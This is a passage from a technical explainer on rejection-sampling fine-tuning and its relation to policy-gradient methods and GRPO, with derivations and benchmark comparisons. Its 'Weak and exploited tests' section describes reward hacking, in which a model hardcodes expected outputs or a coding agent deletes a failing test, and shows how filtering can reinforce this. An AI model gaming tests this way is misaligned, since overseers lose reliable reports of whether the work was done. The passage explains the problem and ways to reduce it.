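Conditioning explains why the filtered solutions are a good target, but it does not show that training towards them is a sound way to raise the pass rate. Singh and colleagues supply that argument for ReST-EM. They start from the quantity one would like to maximise, the logarithm of the pass rate:

log p_θ(x) = log Σ π_θ(y | x) · 1[y is correct].

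The sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Expectation-maximization replaces it with a lower bound that is easier to handle. Take any distribution q that gives some probability to every correct response and none to wrong ones. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log p_θ(x) = log E_q[π_θ(y | x) / q(y | x)] ≥ E_q[log π_θ(y | x) − log q(y | x)] = −KL(q‖π_θ).

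The method then alternates two steps, each of which raises the bound.

1. **The E-step** keeps the model fixed and chooses the best q. The answer is the success-conditioned distribution of the current model. Its divergence from the model is log(1/p), so the bound equals log p exactly.
2. **The M-step** keeps q fixed and changes the model to bring KL(q‖π_θ) down. Since log q does not depend on θ, this means maximising E_q[log π_θ(y | x)], which is maximum-likelihood training on samples from q.

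Sampling solutions and discarding the wrong ones is a way of drawing from q, so the E-step corresponds to the Generate step of ReST-EM and the M-step to its Improve step. Together they give a chain of inequalities:

log p_new ≥ −KL(q‖π_new) ≥ −KL(q‖π_old) = log p_old.

The pass rate cannot fall if the M-step brings the model closer to q. With many problems, this guarantee applies to the average of log p over the training set, provided that every problem has equal weight. The pass rate on a single problem may still fall, and raising the average of log p is a different goal from raising the average pass rate. The argument also assumes access to q, but a real training set contains only a few samples from it and may miss path B.

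If the M-step were perfect, the model would equal q after one round and every answer would be correct. Actual training falls well short of this, so later rounds can still improve the model. The same parameters have to fit thousands of problems, developers stop training early to avoid overfitting, and some problems have no correct samples in the first round.

The derivation also shows that the method is close to the policy gradient. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that the gradient of log p, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly, equals the average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over the model's correct responses. For any one problem, the first training step on fresh filtered samples therefore points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step with rewards of 1 and 0. Later steps differ because ReST-EM keeps using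 the samples from the start of the round instead of drawing new ones. Singh and colleagues consider this an advantage for large models, where continual sampling during training takes a lot of compute.

### The same distribution as a limit of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π. It then maximises the average reward minus β · KL(π′‖π), where π′ is the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

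π_β(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. In the running example it gives:

| Penalty β | Path A | Path B | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no change) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
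| 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

As the penalty approaches zero, the optimum approaches the success-conditioned distribution. Path A remains five times as likely as path B throughout.

At β = 0 exactly, the reward alone no longer determines the answer. A model that always follows path A is optimal, and so is one that always follows path B. The limit selects the least drastic of these solutions. For any distribution q′ over correct responses,

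KL(q′‖π) = KL(q′‖q) + log(1/p),

and the first term on the right is never negative. So 2.8 nats is the smallest divergence at which a model can always be right on this problem, and q is the only distribution that achieves it. Exact conditioning makes the model fully reliable on a training problem and changes it no more than that requires.

### Imitation as a lower bound on expected reward

A second derivation, from the literature on filtered behaviour cloning, uses the pass rate instead of its logarithm. Qin and Springenberg apply it to language models and credit the underlying inequality to older work on reward-weighted regression, which trains a policy to imitate actions in proportion to their reward.

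Let π₀ be the sampling policy, meaning the model that wrote the solutions, and let p₀ be its pass rate. The average reward of a new model π_θ is an average over what π_θ would write, but one can rewrite it as an average over the old samples by weighting each sample:

J(θ) = E_π₀[u · r(x, y)], with u = π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

The ratio u is an importance weight. A response that the new model writes twice as often as the old one counts double. The rewriting works only if the old model gives some probability to everything the new one might write. For every positive number u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting the right-hand side for u gives

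J(θ) ≥ p₀ + p₀ · E_q[log π_θ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)].

Only log π_θ depends on the parameters in training, so maximising the bound is once again the same as fine-tuning on the correct samples. Qin and Springenberg drop the constant terms because they do not affect training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) also omits them, giving the bound as p₀ times the average log-probability of the correct samples. That version is true but uninformative, because it is never above zero and any success rate is already known to be at least zero. With the constants, the bound equals the actual pass rate at the start of training, when the new and old models are identical.

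The two sides of u ≥ 1 + log u are equal only at u = 1, so they soon differ as training raises u for correct responses. When the model reaches q, each correct response has u = 16.7, while 1 + log u is only 3.8. The next table compares the pass rate with both bounds for four models. The expectation-maximization column shows the bound on log p converted into a bound on p.

| Model | Path A | Path B | Pass rate | Bound from expectation-maximization | Bound from u ≥ 1 + log u |
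|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.168 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.164 |
| Success-conditioned | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.229 |

Model 2 solves the problem more often than Model 1, yet both bounds rank it lower. Model 2 improved only on path A, and an imitation loss penalises its weakness on path B even though one reliable path is enough for a correct answer. Fine-tuning on the filtered samples would therefore favour the less accurate model.

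This does no harm if training can reach q, where the pass rate is 1. It matters when the model cannot fit every solution to every problem, or when rewards are random. Qin and Springenberg illustrate random rewards with two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. If the old policy pulled both equally often, a third of the successful pulls would be of the worse lever. A policy that imitates the successful pulls would succeed five times in six, although it could succeed every time by pulling only the better lever.

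*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes the same effect as a pull towards the old samples. With only positive examples, the loss measures the model's divergence from a reward-weighted version of the sampling policy. This limits progress until the model draws new samples. A new round resets the comparison because the new sampling policy has u = 1 for every response.

### Importance weighting

Drawing new samples is expensive, and Qin and Springenberg propose a way to tighten the bound without doing so. Their method, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), multiplies the loss on each correct sample by

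w(y) = π_lag(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

where π_lag is a slightly older copy of the model in training. A solution counts for more if the model has become more likely to write it since sampling. If Model 2 in the table were the lagged copy, path A would have a weight of 8 and path B a weight of 1. The samples contain A and B in a ratio of 5 to 1, and the weights turn this into 40 to 1, which is the ratio in which Model 2 itself writes them. As the lagged copy approaches the current model, the update approaches the one that a policy gradient would compute from fresh samples. Weighting thus corrects for the age of the samples. It cannot add a solution that the old model never wrote.

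A solution's weight is a product over its tokens, so it can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has become only 1% more likely, the whole solution gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such solutions would dominate training. In their language-model experiments, Qin and Springenberg limit each token's contribution to between 0.2 and 1.8, then clip the weight of the whole solution as well. Clipping makes the lower bound looser, but the bound remains valid for any positive weights.

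They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with a curated set of about 1,000 worked solutions. The card for the released model compares it with s1.1-32B, which other researchers produced by ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning (s1.1-32B) | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 60.0% | 53.3% |
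| MATH500 | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.6% | 64.1% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH500 is a sample of problems from MATH, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. Qin and Springenberg emphasise the ten-point gain on AIME 2024, which is only three of the exam's 30 problems. On the first AIME paper of 2025, which has 15 problems, the weighted model solved one fewer. The differences on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond are smaller than a percentage point. These results are too mixed to show a general advantage. The training data were also curated solutions that Qwen2.5-32B had not written itself, so the results do not test the method on a model's own filtered samples, where the sampling policy is known exactly.

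*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces a method that restricts how far each update can move the model, and reran iw-SFT as a baseline with the same token limits. The two methods behaved similarly during training, but the new one performed better at the end.

Zhu and colleagues found another danger in weights that depend on the model being trained. They studied Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a related method that weights each example by the model's current probability of producing it. Likely examples get more weight, which makes them even more likely, so the model learns from a shrinking part of its data. With 10,000 medical training questions, this method lowered LLaMA 2 7B's average on three medical benchmarks from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model raised Dynamic Fine-Tuning's average to 42.0%. Ordinary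 fine-tuning with the same penalty reached 31.0%, so the gain came from combining the penalty with the weighting.

Importance weighting also reduces the influence of rare correct solutions. If a correct solution has become ten times less likely since it was sampled, its weight is 0.1, so it has little effect on training, even though it may be just the kind of solution the model needs more training on. For this reason, the tapered method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* leaves correct samples unweighted and uses importance weights only to limit the effect of wrong ones.

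### From training problems to new ones

These guarantees apply only to problems in the training set. A program that stored one correct solution for each training problem would satisfy every inequality above but be useless on any other problem. Improvement on new problems depends on whether the parameter changes that make one correct solution more likely also help on other problems, which the mathematics of conditioning does not guarantee. For example, ReST-EM's second round on APPS improved performance on the training problems but not on the test problems.

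To explain when learning transfers to test problems, Chen, Gao and Wu estimate how fast test accuracy should rise at the start of training with a simple policy gradient and rewards of 1 and 0. The main term in their estimate is the inner product of two average gradients, one from correct responses to training problems and one from correct responses to test problems. It is positive when the changes that help on the training set also help on the test set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two gradients are the same on average, and the term cannot be negative. A second term represents noise in the updates and can reduce accuracy. Chen, Gao and Wu omit it from further analysis, assuming a small learning rate, large batches and a model that is still far from its final state.

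The same calculation assigns an effect to each sample based on how well its gradient aligns with the gradient for the test problems. Two correct solutions can differ greatly in this alignment. Chen, Gao and Wu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 690 correct solutions to MATH problems, all generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 23.8% to 18.4%. They then fine-tuned the original small model on 500 solutions sampled from a version of it that had been trained with GRPO. The resulting model matched Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

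A solution's usefulness for training depends on more than its correctness. Solutions from a closely related model helped much more than those from a stronger but very different one. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that model-written solutions worked better than human ones. Part of the difference may come from length and format, since DeepSeek-R1 writes long solutions that a small model may not be able to finish.

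Supervised fine-tuning has a reputation for memorising where reinforcement learning generalises, and the choice of data may also explain some of that reputation. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that the source and amount of training data strongly affect how well fine-tuned models generalise. Supervised fine-tuning could generalise better than reinforcement learning when it used a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled solutions as reinforcement learning did.

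### Problems with no correct sample

The formula for q divides by p, so it is undefined for a problem that the model never solves. In practice, the M-step also ignores a problem in any round that produces no correct sample for it, even if p is above zero. With 32 samples, this happens 14% of the time at a pass rate of 0.06 and 85% of the time at 0.005.

Davis and Recht argue that if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer to a problem, no version of the policy gradient will make progress on it, and neither will imitation. When the model fails on its own, developers can supply a hint, as in STaR, or a human-written solution.

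If none of the model's sampled solutions to a problem is correct, the problem adds nothing to the training set, and the model can improve on it only through what it learns from other problems. Suppose the problem's pass rate is 0.001, and a round of training on easier problems raises it to 0.05. The chance of at least one correct solution among 32 samples then rises from 3% to 81%, so the problem will probably enter the training set in the next round. Conditioning on correct solutions can then raise the pass rate further, but the rise from 0.001 to 0.05 came entirely from generalisation.

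## What goes wrong when a model trains only on its own correct answers?

A real training set is a small sample from the success-conditioned distribution. It contains few or no solutions to hard problems, omits uncommon methods, and includes faulty reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches the right answer. The remedies can conflict, because sampling hard problems more heavily tends to add more faulty reasoning.

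### Hard problems drop out

Sixteen samples contain an average of 0.16 correct solutions for a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, and 14.4 for one with a pass rate of 0.9. For the harder problem, they contain no correct solution 85% of the time. If developers pool all the correct solutions, the easier problem gets 90 times as much weight in training. The guarantee from expectation-maximization then applies to a weighted average in which progress on hard problems hardly counts.

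*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang et al., 2024) measured this imbalance in part of MetaMathQA, a training set where GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to the MATH training problems. MATH grades its problems by difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 is the largest group. The filtered set had no new solution for 51.1% of the level 5 problems, and only 10.5% of its solutions were for problems at that level.

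A model that samples its own training data also collects few correct solutions to hard problems. Chaudhry drew 192 solutions from the base model for each of 100 puzzles. Thirty-four of the puzzles were hard, meaning that at most one of eight earlier samples had been correct. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions (7.5%) were for these hard puzzles, and five of the 100 puzzles had no correct solutions. After fine-tuning on filtered solutions, accuracy on hard test puzzles was between 23.3% and 29.7%, depending on the training set, compared with 29.0% for the base model. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of solutions per puzzle or sampling in a more balanced way might have helped, but did not test either.

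A cap like the one in ReST-EM removes surplus solutions to easy problems but still leaves hard ones with too few. Difficulty-Aware Rejection Tuning (DART), a method from Tong and colleagues, instead varies the number of samples per problem. Its "Uniform" version samples until each problem has 40 correct solutions. Its "Prop2Diff" version makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest. Both versions stop at a maximum number of attempts per problem, so a few problems miss their target.

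The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on about 590,000 examples built in each way.

| Model trained | Equal sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gains came mostly on harder tests. With Prop2Diff, Llama 3 8B scored 46.6% on MATH instead of 39.7%, but its GSM8K score fell from 81.7% to 81.1%. One model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote the solutions for all three datasets, so the differences come from how the solutions are spread over the problems. But the trained models were therefore learning from a teacher. The closest case to self-training was DeepSeekMath-7B, which is from the same family as the teacher and gained only about one point. Tong and colleagues think its extensive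 mathematical pre-training had already covered most of what it could learn from these problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions.

Hard problems also seem to need many solutions each. When Tong and colleagues added a single solution for each problem that equal sampling had missed, MATH accuracy hardly improved. Easy problems needed far fewer, since making sure that each had one solution raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points when the training set was small.

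Rebalancing takes a lot of sampling. For a dataset of 585,000 examples, Uniform needed about 5 million samples to meet the target on 90% of problems, and Prop2Diff needed more than 15 million. Tong and colleagues went beyond 95%, which took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on a single A100 processor. They argue that this sampling only has to be done once, since other developers can reuse the data. But self-training in rounds repeats the sampling, because each new model has to write its own solutions.

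#### Dividing a fixed budget

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, ask how to divide a fixed number of samples among the problems. Their method, GVM-RAFT, aims to make the training gradient as precise as possible. If problem i has pass rate p_i and gets n_i samples, the noise it adds to the gradient is at most

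G_i² / (p_i · n_i),

where G_i measures the typical size of the gradient from one of its correct solutions. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum of these terms is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i / √p_i. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 therefore gets five times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 0.25, if their gradients are equally large. It still yields only a fifth as many correct solutions, but that is better than the twenty-fifth it would yield under equal sampling. The theoretical version of the method also averages over each problem's correct solutions, so that every problem counts equally in the update.

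The rule would spend most of the budget on problems that the model can't solve or that have a wrong answer on file. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which changes the allocation to

n_i ∝ G_i / √(p_i + α / p_i^(β−1)).

The constants α and β control how early the method gives up on a problem. With α = 0.001 and β = 2, chosen here for illustration, and equal gradients, the allocations are:

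| Pass rate | Samples without penalty | Samples with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 0.5 |

Both columns count samples relative to the problem with a pass rate of 0.25. The penalty shifts samples from problems the model almost never solves, which DART would keep sampling, to moderately hard ones. The pass rates are estimates from a small first batch, and a problem with no correct solution in that batch gets no further samples.

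Yao and colleagues compared their method with RAFT++, a form of RAFT that samples throughout training and limits the size of each update. Their method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. As with DART, the stronger model gained little, with the 7B version rising only from 49.06% to 49.13%. The smaller model also reached a given accuracy in a quarter to half as many update steps. The saving in compute is smaller because the method also needs extra samples to estimate the pass rates.

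### Variety shrinks

A problem can stay in the training set while some ways of solving it disappear. Suppose a model uses method A with probability 0.49 and method B with probability 0.01, and otherwise fails. Sixteen samples include method B only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, training reinforces only method A, which may make B less likely. If B's probability falls to 0.002, the next sixteen samples include it only 3% of the time.

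B can also be overrepresented by chance. If it appears once among eight correct solutions, its share is 12%, well above its true share of 2%. These errors balance out on average, but a method that has almost vanished is rarely sampled again, so the risk of losing it for good grows with every round. Taking more samples reduces the risk, since 256 samples would include B 92% of the time.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove for a simple case that training a model only on its own correct answers can make it collapse onto one of them. Their model chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. They train it by REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a good action and 0 for the bad one, which amounts to imitating only the good samples and updating the model after each one. With small enough steps, the model almost certainly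 ends up choosing one good action nearly all the time. Chance decides which one, because each success makes the same action more likely to be sampled again.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents the collapse by preserving the original proportions of the good actions, but the model never becomes more varied than it was at the start. Language models are more complicated because learning one solution also changes the probabilities of others, so the proof shows a tendency but not its speed.

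#### Too much training on the same data

Variety can also shrink when no method is missing from the data. Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over 30,000 examples from MetaMath. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions, so the model wasn't losing methods through its own sampling. Pass@1 on GSM8K kept rising, while pass@k at larger k peaked early and then fell. The final answers, the sequences of arithmetic operations and the meaning of the text all became more alike across 100 samples per test problem.

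Dang and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes pass@k to fall while pass@1 improves. Once a model fits its training examples, further training can still reduce the loss by making its predictions more extreme. They reproduced the same pattern in a simple linear classifier, whose probabilities moved towards 0 and 1 during training.

They also derive a bound that relates pass@k to the spread of pass rates. If ρ is the pass rate of a randomly chosen test problem, then for k of at least 2,

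average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average of 1 − ρ)² + Var(ρ)]^(k/2).

At k = 2 the bound is exact. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first solves every problem half the time, so it has no variance across problems and its pass@2 is 75%. The second always solves the same half of the problems, so its variance is 0.25 and its pass@2 is 50%. Further training pushed Gemma towards the second pattern. For larger k the bound can be loose. At k = 10 it gives a maximum of 97% for the second model, although the true score is still 50%.

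#### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

The remedy that Dang and colleagues propose is to average the parameters of two models from the same training run:

w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late.

This averaging technique, WiSE-FT, comes from earlier work on making fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data. In the main experiments, the early checkpoint comes from the end of the first pass over the data. The averaged model kept most of the early checkpoint's variety and matched or exceeded the late checkpoint's pass@1. On MATH500, it also did 5–7% better than the late checkpoint when majority voting or a reward model chose among several samples. GRPO then improved the averaged model faster than it improved either checkpoint.

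Raising the sampling temperature did not have the same effect, because it made pass rates less extreme but individual solutions less accurate. Averaging requires no further training, only a saved checkpoint. But Dang and colleagues tested it on models of up to seven billion parameters that learned from other models' solutions. They did not test whether it stops solutions from becoming less varied over several rounds of self-training.

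#### Variety over repeated rounds

In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model on the human solutions in MATH, then trained it on its own solutions for nine rounds. In each round, they drew 32 new samples per problem and continued training from the latest model, a version they call "online RFT". The last column of the next table gives the share of problems with at least four distinct correct solutions among 32 samples.

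| Training method, tested on MATH | pass@1 | pass@32 | Four correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| ReST-EM | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Online RFT | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Online RFT with step scores | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

Online RFT raised pass@1 by six points but lowered pass@32 by 3.6 points. The share of distinct equations among correct solutions also fell sharply over the rounds. However, more problems had four distinct correct solutions than before training. The model no longer solved some problems that it used to solve only occasionally, but it solved others more reliably.

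The drop in pass@32 was only 0.4 points on GSM8K, and on APPS coding problems, where the experiment used Llama 3 8B, pass@32 rose from 43.5% to 45.8%. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with ReST-EM also had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. So a model's solutions can become less varied without reducing the number of problems it can solve.

The step scores in the table come from a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. Zeng and colleagues add a solution's lowest step score to the verifier's score and keep the solution if the total exceeds a threshold. They suggest that checking only the answers leads to uniform reasoning, and that the step scores favour good solutions of several kinds.

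B-STaR also adjusts the sampling temperature and the threshold in every round. It computes a "balance score" for each problem from n, the number of selected solutions, and n′, the number of those that are correct and distinct.

min(n′ / n*, 1) · n′ / n,

where n* is the number of correct solutions the developers want per problem. If n* is 8, two selected solutions that are both correct score 0.25, while ten that include eight distinct correct ones score 0.8. The method tries several settings on 600 training problems and uses the one with the highest average score. In practice it began at a temperature of 0.5, when the model was weak and needed careful sampling, and rose to 1.1 as the model improved.

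Adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0% on MATH, adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%, and adjusting both gave 27.8%. With the stronger Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of adjusting both over online RFT with step scores shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4.

In Chaudhry's more recent measurement, one round of filtered fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of sampled solutions by about 9 to 12 points but did not raise pass@64. This result is less informative about variety because the base model's pass@64 was already close to 100%.

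#### Solutions from another model

Another model can supply methods that the learner would almost never write itself. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that this other model need not be stronger. They sampled 10 solutions per problem from Gemma2-27B and 30 from Gemma2-9B, using about the same compute for each. On MATH, the smaller model solved 6% more problems and produced 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Gemma2-27B performed a relative 4.3% better after training on the smaller model's solutions than after training on its own.

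The smaller model's set also covered more problems, so the result doesn't show that new methods caused the gain. Bansal and colleagues tested the value of variety separately by keeping only one correct solution per problem from that set, instead of an average of 11. The number of problems stayed the same, but every model they trained did worse, including Gemma2-9B trained on its own solutions. Several solutions per problem therefore help even when one model wrote them all.

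### Flawed reasoning passes

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts some unsound solutions. Let α be the probability that a solution is sound, and ε the probability that an unsound one passes anyway. The flawed share of the accepted solutions is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of flawed solutions (ε = 0.02). If half of all solutions are sound, 2% of the accepted ones are flawed. The flawed share rises to 15% when a tenth of solutions are sound, and to 66% when only one in a hundred is. Accepted solutions to hard problems are therefore more likely to be flawed, even with the same ε, because fewer of the model's solutions are sound.

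Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and asked human experts and two language models to check the accepted solutions.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
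| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The experts found flaws in about half of the accepted solutions to the hardest group of problems. The flawed share of a whole training set is probably lower, because the grouping leaves out problems that the model always solves, where lucky answers should be rarer. Even so, the trend is a concern for methods such as DART, which may sample a hard problem thousands of times. Tong and colleagues did not check the reasoning in their solutions. Their gains on hard benchmarks suggest that the extra solutions did more good than harm, although those benchmarks also check only final answers.

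Rao and colleagues found some evidence that more sampling can hurt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer a correct solution to a wrong one. Sixteen samples per problem produced three times as many training pairs as two samples, but average accuracy was lower, at 20.7% compared with 21.7%. The difference is small, and repeated runs varied by about half a point. The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct solutions without comparing them to wrong ones.

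#### Does the model learn the flaws?

Bansal and colleagues could compare flaws in the training data with the behaviour of the models trained on it. They checked 50 accepted solutions each from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B by hand, and 500 each with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate of flawed reasoning was higher for the 9B model, by 7% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. Fifty solutions are too few to measure such differences precisely, but the automatic check gave similar results.

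Gemini found flawed reasoning in about the same share of correct answers from models trained on the smaller model's solutions as from models trained on the larger one's, even though the smaller model's solutions contained more of it. One possible reason is that flawed solutions go wrong in many different ways, while sound ones reinforce each other. But only a language model checked the trained models' reasoning, and the judges in Rao and colleagues' experiment missed at least half of the flaws that people found. Gemini agreed better with human judgement on Bansal and colleagues' training data, which makes their result more credible. Both training datasets were only moderately flawed, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can safely learn from data in which half the reasoning is wrong.

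#### Weak and exploited tests

Unit tests let through faulty programs in a similar way. If the tests for a sorting function never include repeated values, a function that deletes duplicates can pass. The formula above still applies, with a higher ε when the tests are few or too easy.

A model can also find a way to pass without attempting the task. It might write a program that returns the expected outputs for the known test inputs, or a coding agent with access to the test file might delete a failing test. Suppose a model solves a task properly 10% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time. After filtering, cheating makes up 9% of the training solutions for that task. If the model solves a harder task properly only 0.1% of the time and cheats at the same rate, cheating makes up 91%. Unlike an arithmetic slip that happens to cancel out, the same trick can work on many tasks, so training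 reinforces it each time. Hiding extra tests from the model and blocking access to the test file both make cheating harder, but someone has to write the extra tests and run them on every sample.

#### What stricter filters cost

Even a perfect filter for reasoning would require more sampling. At Rao and colleagues' human-measured rates, collecting the same number of solutions would take about 1.4 times as many samples for the easiest group of problems and twice as many for the hardest. Without the extra sampling, a stricter filter would remove hard problems from the training set and worsen the imbalance in difficulty.

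Available filters let many flawed solutions through. The better of the two language-model judges flagged 24.4% of accepted solutions in the hardest group, while people found flaws in 49%. Even if all its flags were right, about a third of the remaining solutions would still be flawed. Bansal and colleagues tested a language model as the filter in place of stored answers. More than 65% of the unfiltered Gemma solutions to MATH problems had a wrong final answer, compared with about 25% of those that passed this filter.

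Process reward models check individual steps, but they must be trained separately and have to score every solution. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, adding step scores to online RFT raised pass@1 from 44.0% to 46.8% on GSM8K and from 23.0% to 23.2% on MATH. They did not measure whether the reasoning became sounder, so it is unclear whether that caused the gains. Their combined score can also accept a solution with a wrong answer if its steps score well enough, whereas an answer check would reject it.

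PACE, a method from Rao and colleagues, avoids heavy sampling by taking two samples per problem. If both are wrong, PACE shows the model one failed attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. This resembles rationalization in STaR and carries the same risk that the model will make up reasoning to fit a known answer. To reduce that risk, PACE removes the final answer from the corrected solution and has the model finish it again without being shown the correct answer. It keeps the solution only if the model reaches the correct answer.

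PACE generated two or three solutions per problem and reached 22.2% on the Llama benchmarks, compared with 20.7% for DPO with sixteen, while using about a fifth of the compute. The check ensures that the written steps lead the model to the answer, but steps with two errors that cancel out would still pass.

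## How does its objective differ from that of GRPO?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO can start from the same sampled solutions and the same right-or-wrong marks, but they weight the solutions differently in training. If all the samples come from the current model, both methods push the model in the same average direction on any one prompt, even though only GRPO uses the wrong solutions. Their objectives then differ in how much they emphasise easy and hard prompts.

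### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, the older policy-gradient method, trains a second neural network to predict how much reward a response should get. GRPO drops this network and compares several responses to the same prompt instead:

1. The current model writes a group of G responses to a prompt. Call this model π_old, because its parameters are about to change.
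2. The verifier gives each response a reward r_i, here 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward standardised within the group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ min(u_i · A_i, clip(u_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A_i) ] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the objective in this form. The importance ratio u_i = π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) measures how much the probability of a response has changed since the model generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. The last term is the KL penalty, where π_ref is usually the model that training started from.

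If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would give each correct response a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. Some implementations of GRPO use the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) shows is larger by a factor of √(G/(G−1)), where G is the group size. This changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54.

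At the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so each response affects the update in proportion to its advantage. The ratios matter when training takes several steps on the same samples. With ε = 0.2, a correct response stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a wrong one once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, because the clipped term is then the smaller of the two and no longer depends on θ. If a wrong response has become more likely, clipping does not apply and training continues to lower its probability.

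Many developers simplify this recipe. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) applies the ratio to each token rather than to the whole response, but takes only one step per batch of samples, so the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. It also omits the KL penalty, leaving only the standardised advantage from GRPO.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that if a share p̂ of the responses in a group is correct, GRPO's advantages are √((1−p̂)/p̂) for correct responses and −√(p̂/(1−p̂)) for wrong ones. If one response in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) calls this an adaptive contrast. GRPO mainly reinforces rare successes when the model is weak and mainly penalises rare failures when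 it is strong.

#### Groups that are all right or all wrong

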